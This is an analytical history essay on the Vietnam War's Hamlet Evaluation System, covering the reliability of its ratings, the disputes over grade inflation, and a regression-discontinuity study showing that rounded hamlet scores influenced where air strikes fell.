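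The instructions caused part of the trouble. Of the 40 advisers, 28 had difficulty matching what they saw to the indicators. Some gave hamlets an E for medical services because no mobile medical team visited, although a good government clinic was five kilometers away and easily reached by motor scooter. The full guidelines allowed a higher grade in that case, but the worksheet listed only the visiting teams. Other advisers complained that the education indicator seemed to count only government schools, although private ones operated throughout the country. Two conscientious advisers could therefore grade the same village school differently. Advisers also remarked that many parts of the United States would have difficulty earning an A for development.

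The confidence rating might have helped readers spot such guesses, but only 13 of the 40 advisers thought it essential. Another 22 considered it too ambiguous to be worth much, and five saw no value in it.

### What the advisers could see

Advisers could rate from personal knowledge only the hamlets they visited. In 39 districts with figures, 16 advisers visited at least 80 percent of the hamlets outside Viet Cong control each month, 10 visited between 60 and 79 percent, and 13 visited fewer than 60 percent. Workload was one reason for the differences. Ten of the 17 advisers with fewer than 40 hamlets reached the 80 percent mark, but only one of the six with 80 or more hamlets did.

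Danger also limited advisers' visits to hamlets. Seven of the 11 advisers who considered their district's security poor visited fewer than 60 percent of their hamlets, compared with three of the 14 who considered it good. The system therefore had its weakest first-hand information about insecure places, where a mistaken grade could matter most.

Pool and colleagues then looked for what distinguished the advisers who agreed with the analysts. For each of the 28 districts, they checked whether the two average ratings were within one letter of each other.

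| Advisers who | Agreed | Advisers who | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| had some language ability | 14 of 16 | had none | 6 of 12 |
| had a civilian adviser in the district | 9 of 9 | had no civilian adviser | 11 of 19 |
| visited at least 80% of hamlets | 10 of 12 | visited fewer | 10 of 16 |
| spent 20 hours or more on the report | 7 of 8 | spent under 10 hours | 8 of 14 |
| rated fewer than 40 hamlets | 9 of 10 | rated 80 or more | 2 of 5 |

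Six advisers who did not speak Vietnamese disagreed with the analysts, and all six had given higher ratings. Where a civilian was present, advisers were also more aware of local politics and the economy, which fits the idea that officers on their own concentrated on military matters.

These findings are tentative, though, because the sample had only 28 districts. If the eight disagreements had been distributed at random, there would have been about a one in forty chance that none occurred in the nine districts with a civilian. That would be persuasive for a single planned test, but this was one of about a dozen comparisons. The sample was also too small to separate possible causes. Perhaps the agency sent civilians to districts that were already easier to rate. The study's advice to teach advisers Vietnamese was still sensible, because they relied so heavily on translators.

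### Optimism without pressure

Several memoirs accuse advisers of inflating their scores. Pool and colleagues looked for inflation and concluded that it was not happening. Staff at the province headquarters denied that they judged a district adviser by his scores. Only one adviser said that he considered how his superior would receive a rating. Two reported pressure from a Vietnamese district chief, but neither gave in. Most monthly changes in the scores were small.

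Most of this evidence came from asking men whether they had distorted their reports, and anonymity only partly removed their reasons to deny it. The record of rating changes is less reassuring than the interviews. It contains more than fifty net rises and about ten net falls when sorted by province and by the adviser's month in the district. This imbalance doesn't prove that ratings were inflated, because conditions may really have improved in 1967, but the researchers acknowledged that advisers might not be reporting declines.

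They also found that advisers were more optimistic overall than the other sources, entirely because of their ratings for development. On security, advisers were no more optimistic than the others and possibly a little less so. The adviser's average was more than a letter grade above the analysts' in seven districts and more than a letter grade below in one. An adviser could honestly rate development higher than the other sources did if he had seen a new school and a new road but not heard what people thought of them.

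The researchers argued that such a leaning would not affect trends. If every report is half a grade too high in both January and June, the change between the two months is still right. This works only if the leaning stays constant. But 10 of the 11 advisers who had served three months or less agreed with the analysts, compared with 8 of the 13 who had served seven months or more, and four of those five disagreements were on the high side. The ratings of an adviser who grew more hopeful during his tour would show false progress until his replacement arrived. The study also compared ratings of each hamlet at only one point in time, so its conclusion that the HES was a reasonably reliable guide to security trends was an inference.

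### Many questions, two dimensions

*Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)*, a statistical study by the defense research institute RAND, also found the split between security and development. The study examined which answers rose and fell together and how few underlying dimensions, called factors, could explain the pattern. Two factors, which RAND identified as security and development, accounted for about 95 percent of the common variance.

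Common variance is the variation that the items share, which excludes anything specific to one item, including error. If the items shared only 40 percent of their variation, two factors explaining 95 percent of that would explain 38 percent of the total. So the result doesn't mean that two questions could have replaced all the others. The answer to a question on drinking water may add little to a general score but still be what an engineer needs to know. Asking about one subject in several ways also lets random errors cancel out.

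It does suggest that a long questionnaire gave less independent information than its length implied. If the same pattern held in the revised HES, many of its answers were not independent, although the computer's calculation assumed they were. A single security score would also have combined two things that were separate in the data.

When one person answers every question about a hamlet, the answers may correlate because conditions in the hamlet do, or because that person has formed a general impression and marks everything to match it. Factor analysis can't distinguish between these explanations, but a second observer can help to. Other observers gave fair support to the advisers' ratings of security but very little to their ratings of development, so the advisers may have rated development consistently while seeing it differently from other observers.

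### The revision and the verdict of 1972

Cooper and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, trace the revised HES partly to two studies that became available early in 1968. One was *A Probabilistic Evaluation of Pacification Indicators*, which the Honolulu firm Pacific Technical Analysts completed that March. It used interviews with experts and a standard decision model to evaluate the indicators, an approach close to the one the revised system adopted. The other was almost certainly the Simulmatics study. CORDS accepted only some of the studies' recommendations. Its staff raised and tested their own criticisms from mid-1968, then ran the old and new systems side by side for six months before the full changeover in January 1970.

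The revision addressed disagreement between observers. Besides replacing the advisers' letters with factual questions, CORDS added a glossary in January 1971 that defined the vaguer words. "Sporadically" meant one to three times a month, for example, and "periodically" meant once a week or more. This improved reliability, because two advisers who knew the same facts were now much more likely to give the same answer. The glossary improved validity only where the confusion was about words, since it couldn't correct an adviser who had the facts wrong.

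To check the facts, CORDS's Pacification Studies Group could send a team of Vietnamese to a district to go through the questions again, or to survey attitudes there and compare them with the ratings. Under Komer, the group reported directly to him, and many of its American officers were outstanding former advisers. Its work became more routine after he left in 1968, according to Cooper and colleagues.

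Their assessment of the HES in 1972 was mixed. They recognized that objective questions made reports uniform, easier to verify and harder to adjust for a superior's benefit. But the adviser was not supposed to know which answers had lowered a hamlet's score, so he couldn't tell from the score what needed fixing. The system also wasted the judgment of highly capable observers by restricting them to fixed answers. They recommended combining an HES-like system with frank written reports from well-qualified people and separate intelligence on the enemy's plans.

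They also wanted senior officials to be very sparing with totals from which the important qualifications had been "summarized out". In 1971, Komer thought that critics objected less to the HES than to the simplistic use of its aggregate scores as proof of progress, and he admitted that the complaint had much merit.

### Right in total, wrong in particular

The system nevertheless produced its best results in aggregate. Suppose the country has 250 districts of 50 hamlets each, and each hamlet's score contains a random error that is typically one grade (a standard deviation of 1). Suppose each adviser also has his own bias, typically half a grade up or down, which affects all his hamlets, and that all advisers are too optimistic by a further half a grade.

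| Typical error from | One hamlet | District average | National average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Each adviser's own leaning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Optimism shared by all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaging reduces random mistakes by the square root of the number of hamlets, so the random error in the average for a district of 50 hamlets is 1 divided by √50, or 0.14 of a grade. In the national average it is close to zero. An adviser's individual leaning remains in his district's average because he rated every hamlet there, but these leanings largely cancel across 250 districts. Averaging doesn't remove the optimism that advisers shared, though subtracting one month's average from another's does if the optimism hasn't changed. In this example the national trend would be very accurate, but random mistakes alone would put about a third of individual hamlets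 off by more than a grade.

Errors that cancel out in the total still matter when someone uses the scores to choose individual hamlets. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hamlets are hostile, and the system misses 30 of those and wrongly marks 30 others as hostile. The official total of 100 is correct, but 30 of the hamlets on the list are not hostile, and the correct total does not help the people who live in them.

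Pool and colleagues understood the distinction but did not apply it consistently. They considered the HES sound for the whole country and for areas down to the district. They trusted a hamlet's overall grade as part of the picture of its district, but thought that some of the indicators behind it were questionable for judging an individual hamlet. The overall grade deserved the same caution, because it matched other observers' assessments less closely than the security ratings alone did. Elsewhere, Pool and colleagues wrote that the system was not yet reliable enough for planning "on a hamlet by hamlet basis", but on the next page they suggested that advisers in the provinces and districts could use the reports to identify priority areas for military operations.

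## Memoirs and archives: how the scores were made and used

Diaries, memoirs, interviews and official files contain evidence of why advisers settled on particular grades and what their superiors did with them. The wartime studies, which compared advisers' ratings with other people's, could not explain either. Officials wanted the HES to provide a measure of progress to show the public and a guide to where they should work next, but using it as a guide made it a less trustworthy measure of progress.

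### The adviser and his informants

In 1967 more than 250 district advisers each rated an average of 37 hamlets a month, according to Daddis. With eighteen indicators per hamlet, each adviser had to give more than 650 letter grades a month. Pool and colleagues compared the ratings of 28 advisers with those of their own analysts. Half of these advisers spent less than ten hours on the whole report, and ten hours allows about 16 minutes per hamlet for an adviser with 37 hamlets. For the revised HES, according to Dell and Querubin, the advisers' subordinates and South Vietnamese district and province heads also collected answers.

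To complete the form, an adviser needed to know about not only fighting but also tax collection, farm output, the cost of living and Viet Cong desertions. The writer William Lederer estimated that 99 percent of Army advisers lacked both the language and the cultural knowledge to understand what was happening in their own districts. He was surely exaggerating, since more than half of those 28 advisers had some language ability, though perhaps not enough to question a wary farmer without an interpreter.

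The people answering advisers' questions had reasons to be careful. A village chief who expected the Viet Cong to outlast the Americans could easily give an adviser false information, and ordinary residents risked their lives if the Viet Cong saw them talking about security with a foreigner in uniform. John Tunney, a congressman who reported on the HES in December 1968, gave this as one of two reasons why the system could not produce an accurate picture, and Belcher recounts that his verdict was "garbage in, garbage out".

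Tunney's other reason was the one-year tour, which left little time to train a replacement and broke the continuity of the observations. *Implementing the Village System*, a history of CORDS, describes a training center that opened in Washington in April 1967 and taught some 2,000 Americans, in courses of up to ten months. But an adviser had to learn in the district which of his village chiefs to believe, and he took most of what he learned with him when he left.

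Advisers also applied their own standards. James Sewell, who served in CORDS, told Daddis that South Korean officers and Americans judged things like the quality of a district hospital differently. A hamlet's grade could therefore change when a new adviser arrived, even if conditions there had not.

### The inflation dispute

An adviser who lowered a grade could upset both his Vietnamese counterpart, the district chief, and his own superiors. He needed the chief's help every day, and the HES required him to keep the chief informed of his ratings, so the chief would learn that the adviser thought the district's hamlets were getting worse. The adviser's superiors wanted to see progress. Sewell remembered "a bit of grade creep even if the situation had not changed that much".

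Mickey Hutchins, a first lieutenant, took up his post within a month of the destruction of a South Vietnamese platoon nearby. He lowered the security ratings of his hamlets and was promptly called to district headquarters, where several colonels from corps headquarters questioned him in a meeting he recalled as "fairly tense". Tunney quoted another officer who got a similar response. The officer said he considered himself honest, but "it may be a long time in hell before I downgrade another hamlet".

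David Donovan's memoir, *Once a Warrior King*, contains the best-known charge that advisers inflated their scores. Kirkus Reviews describes him as an idealistic first lieutenant who led a four-man team in the Mekong Delta in 1969.

Scores could become inflated without anyone inventing a success. If lowering a grade brought a visit from colonels and raising one brought no trouble, an adviser who was unsure whether a hamlet had slipped from C to D would tend to leave it at C. Over many months, advisers would report small gains but not small declines. Ratings rose more often than they fell in 1967, which fits this pattern but does not prove it.

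Pool and colleagues studied the advisers of 1967 and concluded that they were not inflating their scores, a finding that defenders of the HES can cite. Donovan served in 1969, after the government had run a campaign explicitly aimed at raising grades. Advisers may have been reasonably candid in 1967 but less so by 1969.

A stronger reply is that scores also fell, so advisers must have reported some bad news. The share of hamlets graded A to C dropped after the Tet Offensive. In data from the revised system, Dell and Querubin found that when bombing damaged a hamlet's security, its score fell in the next quarter. The scores could still have had a constant optimistic bias, and an event as conspicuous as Tet was hard to leave out. Even under the revised system, any officer could guess that reporting fewer attacks would help a hamlet's score.

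General Westmoreland suspected that the scores were inflated. After a briefing on the HES in May 1967, he wrote in his journal that facts would probably again reveal "distortion of reports on the optimistic side", and that this had plagued the war from the beginning. His note deserves more weight than most later recollections because he wrote it at the time, in private, about his own command. The evidence as a whole makes it very likely that there was pressure against lowering grades, but nobody has shown how much this pressure raised the average.

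### Figures for the public

MACV gave HES figures to the press before it had confirmed them. It had warned in its own papers that the results might not be reliable until mid-1967, and in June it still lacked a complete list of hamlets. From May to October it reported that the number of hamlets rated A was growing steadily. But in June Richard Holbrooke, then a Foreign Service officer, told the White House that the year's pacification program was "in deep trouble almost everywhere in Vietnam".

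By late summer newspapers were calling the war a stalemate. President Johnson's administration responded with a publicity campaign, and in late September Johnson ordered MACV and the embassy to search urgently for chances to present "sound evidence of progress". The HES suited this purpose because it produced a new national figure every month, and the figure was usually rising. In its year-end assessment, the Pacific Command acknowledged that the HES and South Vietnamese government figures for the population living in secure areas differed. It used the HES figure, which was higher, to claim 66 percent of the population.

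The gains were small compared with CORDS's own plans. In the agency's first six months, the number of hamlets rated secure rose by 268, while the goal for the year was 1,103. Some public claims had no statistics behind them. Westmoreland said on television in November that he found "an attitude of confidence and growing optimism" across the country, but none of MACV's statistical reports measured attitudes at the time.

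Reporters questioned Robert Komer, the head of CORDS, about the figures at a press conference in Saigon on 1 December 1967. One pointed out that the "secured" population had grown by 500,000 during the year, while about 500,000 people had moved into refugee camps. He asked whether the advisers were simply counting refugees. Komer didn't deny it. He said it depended on how one defined a refugee, and that people who came into secure areas did improve the security figures. He also didn't deny that a hamlet might look secure because its young men were dead or fighting elsewhere, even if its people were loyal to the Viet Cong.

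The Tet Offensive began two months later, and critics complained that the HES had failed to predict it. This is a little unfair as a criticism of the system, which recorded conditions in hamlets and could not detect plans for a nationwide attack. But officials had presented the rising grades as evidence that the United States was winning, and Tet was a reasonable test of that claim.

George Allen, the CIA officer who helped design the system, said at a 1985 conference that the program had started with about 13,000 hamlets and that some 2,000 had since disappeared. He blamed American military operations, particularly bombing, for driving people away. The disappearances could have raised the percentage of hamlets counted as secure even if no hamlet had become safer. For example, if 4,000 of 10,000 hamlets are secure, the share is 40 percent. If 1,000 of the insecure hamlets then vanish from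 the list, the share rises to 44 percent.

After Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, White House officials considered the system's findings vague and ambiguous and recognized that claims based on HES scores provoked skepticism. Under one narrower test, the government controlled a hamlet if an official or a local administration was continuously present and local forces protected it adequately. This test omits schools, health and the economy, but its result has a more precise meaning than an HES grade of B.

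### When the grade became the goal

The Accelerated Pacification Campaign ran from November 1968 to January 1969. *Civic Action* (Christiansen, 1998), an Air Force history, describes it as a South Vietnamese effort to extend government control throughout the country. The planners used the HES to choose hamlets graded D and E, which they tried to raise to C or better. Many of these hamlets had been without a government representative since Tet or earlier. US Army units supported the campaign more heavily than they had any earlier pacification effort, and American officials in Saigon regarded it as a turning point.

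In January 1969, 60 percent of hamlets were graded A to C. Some of the rise to that level must have been real, because the Viet Cong were still weak after their losses at Tet. The CIA found that Viet Cong directives called for strong action against the campaign but that little followed, which it interpreted as a sign of weakness.

Once the campaign had made higher grades its goal, a higher grade was weaker evidence that a hamlet had improved. Sending in a militia platoon and an official would raise the indicators for defense and government almost at once, whether or not they stayed or the residents wanted them. Advisers also knew which hamlets their superiors expected to improve.

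Choosing targets by their low grades would have produced apparent gains even without these pressures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a province has 1,000 hamlets in C condition and 500 in D condition. Advisers grade 80 percent of each group correctly, 10 percent one grade too high and 10 percent one grade too low, with new random errors every month. They will give a D to 400 of the true D hamlets and to 100 of the true C hamlets. If a campaign selects those 500 and does nothing, the next report will show:

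| Hamlets selected because of their D grade | Number | Graded C or better next month |
|---|---|---|
| True condition C | 100 | 90 |
| True condition D | 400 | 40 |
| Total | 500 | 130 |

The campaign would appear to have improved 26 percent of its hamlets. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, because cases selected for an extreme measurement tend to look more ordinary when measured again. The real regression effect was probably smaller than in the example, because an adviser who misjudged a hamlet one month might well misjudge it again the next. Planners could have estimated the effect by comparing the chosen hamlets with similar D and E hamlets they left out.

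The planners could reasonably use the grades to choose hamlets, because a rough national list was better than none. But to judge whether the campaign had worked, they needed a measure that they had not used to choose targets.

### Belief, abstraction and Komer's defense

Daddis argues that measurement failed because the Americans collected far too much data and analyzed far too little of it. The HES alone generated about 90,000 pages of reports a month, and the US Army in Vietnam produced 14,000 pounds of paper a day. Alain Enthoven, the Pentagon's leading advocate of systems analysis, had warned in October 1966 against overloading the system with reporting requirements. At one regular briefing, staff officers showed Westmoreland and his commanders 65 charts on the progress of the war. The briefing officer told Daddis that no senior general showed more interest in one indicator than in another.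 Officers then turned to the summary figures that showed improvement.

Westmoreland noted his doubts about the data in May 1967, and MACV ordered an outside study of the HES in June, so Daddis goes too far when he writes that no one in Saigon questioned the data's accuracy late that year. These doubts seem to have had little effect on what the command published. Officials could use a figure without believing it, and more accurate data would have done little to fix that, since the people issuing the figures already knew about many of the problems.

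Feichtinger (2022), in *Computing Counterinsurgency*, examines the HES as an early database. He similarly concludes that policymakers and the military accepted only its most highly aggregated results, even as successive revisions refined the system. He also argues that the HES could not keep track of a population on the move, especially refugees, and Komer's answers about the camps support this. Feichtinger adds that the numbers encouraged and justified deep interventions in rural life. The Accelerated Pacification Campaign is consistent with this, although the government had been forcibly resettling farmers for years before the HES existed.

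Belcher objects to reducing hamlets to scores at all. He uses the phrase "embodied sensors" to describe how the form trained advisers to notice whatever had a box on the worksheet and pass over the rest. The computer then reduced their observations to a letter, and commanders planned as if the letter were the hamlet. Belcher calls this a form of violence. He thinks critics like Tunney, who complained about bad data, missed the point because they never doubted that a computer could give an objective picture if the data were good.

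Belcher is right that accuracy would not have solved everything. Even an accurate E rating would have left a planner knowing nothing about the families who lived in the hamlet or why they had stayed. But any report leaves things out, including the long written ones that the HES replaced, and Belcher himself describes how prejudice affected what advisers thought of the Vietnamese. His comparison with later "real time" systems is also weak, since the HES took in one report per hamlet each month. The weakest part of his argument is the link between the abstraction and the deaths he partly blames on it. His evidence mainly concerns the system's design in 1966 and 1967. To establish the link, he would need evidence of decisions to use force that depended on a hamlet's rating, and planners did not use the scores in choosing air strikes until 1970.

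Komer thought the critics misunderstood the purpose of the system, which "was designed for management, not just progress reporting". He told Johnson in October 1967 that the war was "so much a matter of little things happening everywhere" that an untrained eye could barely see results. Only a system that collected the little things could show those results. In a 1967 press briefing that Young quotes, he praised the computer's flexibility and said it could answer questions on any of fifty facets of a hamlet. In a survey after the war, 75 percent of generals broadly agreed with him, saying that the HES "had weaknesses but was about as good as could be devised".

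The defense is persuasive about the system's design. William Knowlton, who worked on pacification at MACV, thought earlier ratings had been much too crude and that the HES let CORDS follow how well its many programs were working. Researchers have since found uses for the detail that senior officials ignored. For instance, *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009) used HES data to study what drove violence against civilians.

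Management by HES was patchier than Komer suggested. James Megellas, a senior CORDS official in the second of the country's four military regions, remembered seeing more charts than ever before. Yet Daddis found that senior CORDS advisers only occasionally met field commanders to relate the HES data to what the troops were doing. The Accelerated Pacification Campaign is the best example of the use Komer had in mind, and it also shows the conflict between using a score to manage the war and using it to show the public progress. When managers use a score to direct their efforts, everyone below them has a reason to raise it, so the public should trust it less as a sign of progress.

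### A database of people

The HES rated places, so even its most detailed report did not show which residents of a D hamlet worked for the Viet Cong. To identify these people, the South Vietnamese government and its American advisers kept records on individuals, mainly through the Phoenix Program, created in 1968 to coordinate the intelligence and police work against the Viet Cong's political organization.

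*Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (Douglass, 2015) analyzes the surviving database, which covers July 1970 to December 1972 and lists 73,712 suspects with up to 45 attributes each. These include job, party membership, place on a blacklist, and whether the authorities had a photograph, fingerprints or an arrest order. District and province staff converted dossiers and reports into a standard format, which operators in Saigon punched onto cards, much as they did with the HES forms.

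| Recorded fate | People | Share of the database |
|---|---|---|
| Captured | 22,215 | 30% |
| Killed | 15,438 | 21% |
| Defected | 12,103 | 16% |
| At large | 23,943 | 32% |

The program called the first three groups "neutralized", and they make up about two-thirds of the list. But 48,074 of the records began only after the person had been killed or captured or had defected, so that share does not measure how often the authorities caught, killed or won over the people they were looking for. The other 25,638 suspects were at large when the staff entered them, and the database records a later neutralization for only 6.6 percent of them. Douglass suspects that even some of these cases are coding errors.

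One of his examples is a Viet Cong official who defected in March 1971 and whose record entered the national database four days later. The official had not been on any blacklist, and the security forces hadn't known of him. His interrogation in July produced a thirty-page report naming 52 other people. Like most suspects' records, his database record described something that had already happened.

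In other cases, officials made the record after a death. Douglass distinguishes operations connected with police and intelligence work from attacks that other forces made and the program reported afterward. If a unit killed a man and an official then listed him as Viet Cong, the entry cannot show what anyone knew about him before he died.

A wrong HES grade put everyone in a hamlet at risk, whatever they had done, while a wrong entry in the suspect database could lead to the arrest or death of one named person. The HES also tried to cover every hamlet every month, so analysts could see places where nothing had happened. The suspect database was more detailed but covered only people who had come to the authorities' attention, so it could not show how many Viet Cong officials the authorities had missed or how many innocent people they had wrongly listed. The suspect files reached the National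 Archives together with HES directories of hamlet codes, ratings and map coordinates, which would have allowed an analyst to look up the rating of a suspect's home hamlet.

### How far to trust the witnesses

The accounts of pressure on advisers come from a handful of people. Well over a thousand officers must have filled in the forms between 1967 and 1973, because there were more than 250 advisers at a time, on one-year tours. The case of the lieutenant whom the colonels questioned shows that a low grade could get an officer into trouble, but not how often this happened. Officers with a grievance may also have been more likely than others to talk to a congressman or write a book.

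The timing of a statement also affects its reliability. Daddis interviewed Sewell, Knowlton and Megellas in 2008, about forty years after the events, when they knew how the war had ended. Komer made his claims of progress while he was running the program and had an interest in its success. The most useful statements are those that went against the speaker's interest when he made them, such as Westmoreland's journal entry and Komer's answers about the refugees.

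Even an honest, well-placed witness would struggle to say whether a grade changed what happened to the people in a hamlet, which is the question that matters most for them. An officer might remember looking at the printout before choosing a target, but he could not know what he would have chosen if the hamlet had received a different letter grade, because hamlets with bad grades usually had other features that attracted attention, such as recent attacks. Finding out requires comparing hamlets that were alike in these respects but received different grades.

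## A natural experiment: whether rounding changed where bombs fell

A hamlet's grade could change where bombs fell only if the people planning air strikes used it, and they often had no fresh intelligence to use instead. The economists Dell and Querubin cite declassified Pentagon studies showing that more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to real-time intelligence. About 10 percent of sorties (flights by a single aircraft) supported ground operations, and most of the others targeted Viet Cong supply lines and insurgents. Corps commanders planned most strikes in advance, under a quota.

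### Quotas and targets

Wade (1968) described the quota system for the Air Force in *Seventh Air Force Tactical Air Control Center Operations*, when the system was a few months old. Until the end of May 1968, a battalion that wanted a planned strike had to send up a request every day with the target's coordinates and description, the time of the attack, the desired result and the recommended ordnance. Each headquarters on the way up to MACV copied the request, merged it with others and ranked them again.

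On 30 May MACV dropped most of this paperwork. It gave the major ground commanders 70 percent of the preplanned sorties as a weekly allotment and did not require them to name targets in advance. They could ask for a share of the other 30 percent each day with a much shorter request. In the planning figures for 9 to 15 July 1968, 436 sorties were available for preplanned missions inside South Vietnam, 306 in the weekly allotments and 130 in the daily ones. Another 132 were held back for emergencies.

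The American commander in Vietnam set the weekly allotments of sorties by weighing factors such as terrain, the strength and mobility of friendly troops, and the "security of population centers". Wade writes that a ground commander was free to use his sorties as he saw fit, within the limits of the aircraft and the control system. A commander with a fixed number of sorties each week needed places to send them, and a list of graded hamlets was one plausible guide. But between November 1967 and May 1968, controllers diverted 19,019 sorties inside South Vietnam from their planned targets to others.

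The document that most directly addresses hamlet security and bombing is a 1969 report from Project CHECO, an Air Force series on the conduct of the air war. According to Dell and Querubin, it lists hamlet security as one factor in allocating the weekly preplanned missions. The other factors were the goals for the military region, the safety of friendly forces, the location of combat battalions and enemy movements.

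The revised HES was still a pilot in 1969, and its scores did not go out to planners until 1970. The report predates that release, so it must describe the older grades or a more general idea of hamlet security. It suggests that planners were probably already used to considering security when the new scores arrived, but it can't show that anyone checked a particular hamlet's new score before sending aircraft there.

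The rules of engagement allowed aircraft to attack a village without warning if fire had come from its vicinity. They also allowed attacks if Americans thought that the villagers were giving the Viet Cong food or information, although they called for a South Vietnamese official's approval "whenever possible". The historian Nick Turse, whom Dell and Querubin cite, found that some of these officials approved all strikes in their region. The bombing was also imprecise. Only half the bombs from an F-105, a common bomber in the war, landed within 447 feet of the target, so a pilot could target a village but could not reliably hit one house in it.

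### Comparing hamlets at a cut-off

Planners aimed strikes at places where they believed the insurgency was strong or growing, so hamlets with low scores would have been hit more often even if no planner had seen the scores. To isolate the effect of the score, Dell and Querubin used regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. A hamlet that barely earned a B should resemble one that barely missed it in almost everything except the letter grade. Attacks, taxes and the strength of the Viet Cong all change gradually as security worsens, so if strikes change suddenly at the cut-off between grades, the most likely explanation is that someone acted on the grade.

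After recalculating the unrounded scores from the archives, the researchers needed to measure how close each hamlet was to a different grade. Because the final grade depended on 19 submodel scores, they treated those scores as coordinates in a 19-dimensional space and measured the straight-line distance to the nearest point where the final grade would change.

Suppose a hamlet scores 4.45 and 4.40 on two submodels. Both scores round to 4, and the two-way table gives a 4. To get a 5, the hamlet would need at least 4.50 on both, so it is short by 0.05 on one and 0.10 on the other. Its distance from the cut-off is √(0.05² + 0.10²), or about 0.11. If it had scored 4.70 and 4.49, the distance would be only 0.01. This measure takes account of the decision tables, because a submodel score close to a rounding point counts only if crossing it would help to change the final grade.

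The statistical model, in simplified form, is:

Later strikes = *J* × Below + trend in distance + quarter + answers + error

"Below" is 1 for a hamlet under the cut-off and 0 for one above it. The trend allows strikes to rise or fall gradually with distance from the cut-off, and its slope can differ on each side of each of the four cut-offs. The other terms adjust for the calendar quarter and the adviser's answers to the questions behind the score. *J* is the sudden change in strikes at the cut-off after accounting for the trend and these other terms.

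The main analysis includes each hamlet only once, in the first quarter when it came close to a cut-off. Bombing might itself push a hamlet toward or away from the next cut-off, so later near misses would be less random. The sample for the next quarter's strikes contains 12,188 hamlets, about as many as the whole system covered. With 19 scores to round, most hamlets evidently came near a cut-off at some point.

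Those hamlets lay in only 2,261 villages, and the strike question covered populated areas of the village, so hamlets in the same village were not independent cases. Dell and Querubin accounted for this when calculating their margins of error, because the large number of hamlets would otherwise have made the results look more certain than they were.

### The jump in strikes

Hamlets just below a cut-off came under fire more often after the score was issued than hamlets just above it. Over the next quarter, their share of months with air or artillery fire in or near a populated area was 5.4 percentage points higher, compared with a sample average of 28 percent. From the next quarter until the American withdrawal, the difference averaged 4.4 points, compared with a sample average of 26 percent.

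| When the fire occurred | Difference just below the cut-off, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter before the score | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| Same quarter as the score | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Next quarter | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Next quarter through withdrawal | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Next quarter, using 1969 scores | −1.6 | 1.9 |
| Next quarter through withdrawal, using 1969 scores | −0.2 | 1.7 |

The standard error shows how far an estimate would typically stray by chance. The 95 percent range for the next quarter runs from about 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points, so there was clearly a jump, but its size is rather uncertain. At the central estimate, 100 hamlets just below a cut-off would together have had about 16 more months with fire in one quarter than 100 hamlets just above it.

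The average hides large differences among the four cut-offs. These are the approximate monthly chances of a strike that Dell and Querubin report:

| Cut-off | Just above | Just below | Share of hamlets in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| B–C | 25% | 30% | 46% |
| C–D | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| D–E | 55% | nearly 75% | 3% |

Missing an A roughly doubled a hamlet's risk of being bombed, although the risk was still low. Dell and Querubin suggest that planners combined several kinds of information and more often gave a hamlet with the higher grade the benefit of the doubt. The risk did not jump at the C–D cut-off, perhaps because planners regarded both grades as contested ground, but the sample there is too small to rule out a modest effect. The jump between D and E is the largest, but it is also the least certain because it rests on fewer than 400 hamlets.

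The chance of being bombed also varied within grades, where rounding made no difference. Hamlets at the top of grade B had about a 10 percent chance of being hit in a given month, and those at the bottom had a 25 percent chance. A planner who saw only the grades would have seen a B in both cases, so the difference must have come from other things that varied with security, such as recent attacks or local reports. Between the bottom of grade A and the top of grade E, the monthly chance rose by about 70 percentage points. About 30 of those points came in jumps at the cut-offs, mostly at D–E, and about 40 came within the grades.

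### Why the gap lasted

Dell and Querubin found that the gap in strikes persisted. If nothing else had happened, we would expect it to fade as new scores replaced the old, because a hamlet that fell just short of a cut-off in one quarter could easily have cleared it in the next.

They explain it as a feedback loop. A low grade brought more strikes in the next quarter, and the strikes worsened security. Advisers reported the worse conditions, and the computer turned their answers into a lower score, which made another strike more likely. The estimates also support the middle of this chain. They imply that falling just below a cut-off made a hamlet three to four percentage points less likely to be in the more secure of two statistical groups in the following quarter.

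The loop would have been hard for a planner to notice. The later scores could be accurate, because security in the hamlet really had declined. Someone checking the record would have found that hamlets with poor grades tended to get worse, and might have concluded that the grades had identified the right places.

The gap could also have lasted because nobody changed the answers on the quarterly forms, which came preprinted with the old ones. A hamlet just below a cut-off would then have stayed there, and its grade would have continued to lead to strikes even if earlier strikes had not affected its security.

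The 1969 scores, which planners did not receive, help to test this. If old answers had kept hamlets on the same side of a cut-off for long, many hamlets just below one in 1969 would still have been below it when the scores began to circulate in 1970, and should then have been bombed more. The difference in bombing through withdrawal was −0.2 points, which counts against old answers as the main explanation. But the standard error was 1.7, so old answers could still have contributed two or three points.

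Planners may also have returned to places they had already struck, whatever the latest grade. The 1969 data can't test this, because the 1969 scores led to no extra strikes that planners could have repeated. Strikes may also have lowered scores directly. One score covered the impact of military activity on the hamlet, and if the question about friendly fire fed into it, a strike would have lowered that score even if the Viet Cong gained nothing. The feedback loop has the best support because there is evidence for each of its steps, but nobody has measured how much of the lasting gap it produced.

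### Checks on the comparison

The comparison works only if hamlets on the two sides of a cut-off were alike before the score went out. Dell and Querubin compared them on 43 characteristics in the preceding quarter, from the presence of guerrillas to access to schools. Two of the differences were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. Hamlets just below the cut-off were slightly less likely to have manufactured goods and food other than rice. These differences are a minor concern because the measures of security matched well. Viet Cong attacks on troops were also similar on both sides of the cut-offs from 1964 to 1969.

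The comparison could also have been biased if advisers had nudged favored hamlets over the cut-offs. That would have left unusually many hamlets just above the cut-offs and unusually few just below, but Dell and Querubin found no such bunching. Advisers would have found it very hard to target a cut-off, because they never saw the unrounded scores and the probabilities used to calculate them were classified. They might still have reported too favorably in general, but that would not have placed a hamlet at 4.50 instead of 4.49.

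They also predicted later strikes on each hamlet from the answers behind its score, without using the score itself. These predictions changed smoothly at the cut-offs, so the answers alone would not have produced a jump. They then shuffled the hamlets' distances from the cut-offs 1,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. The real jump was far larger than nearly all the jumps in the shuffled data.

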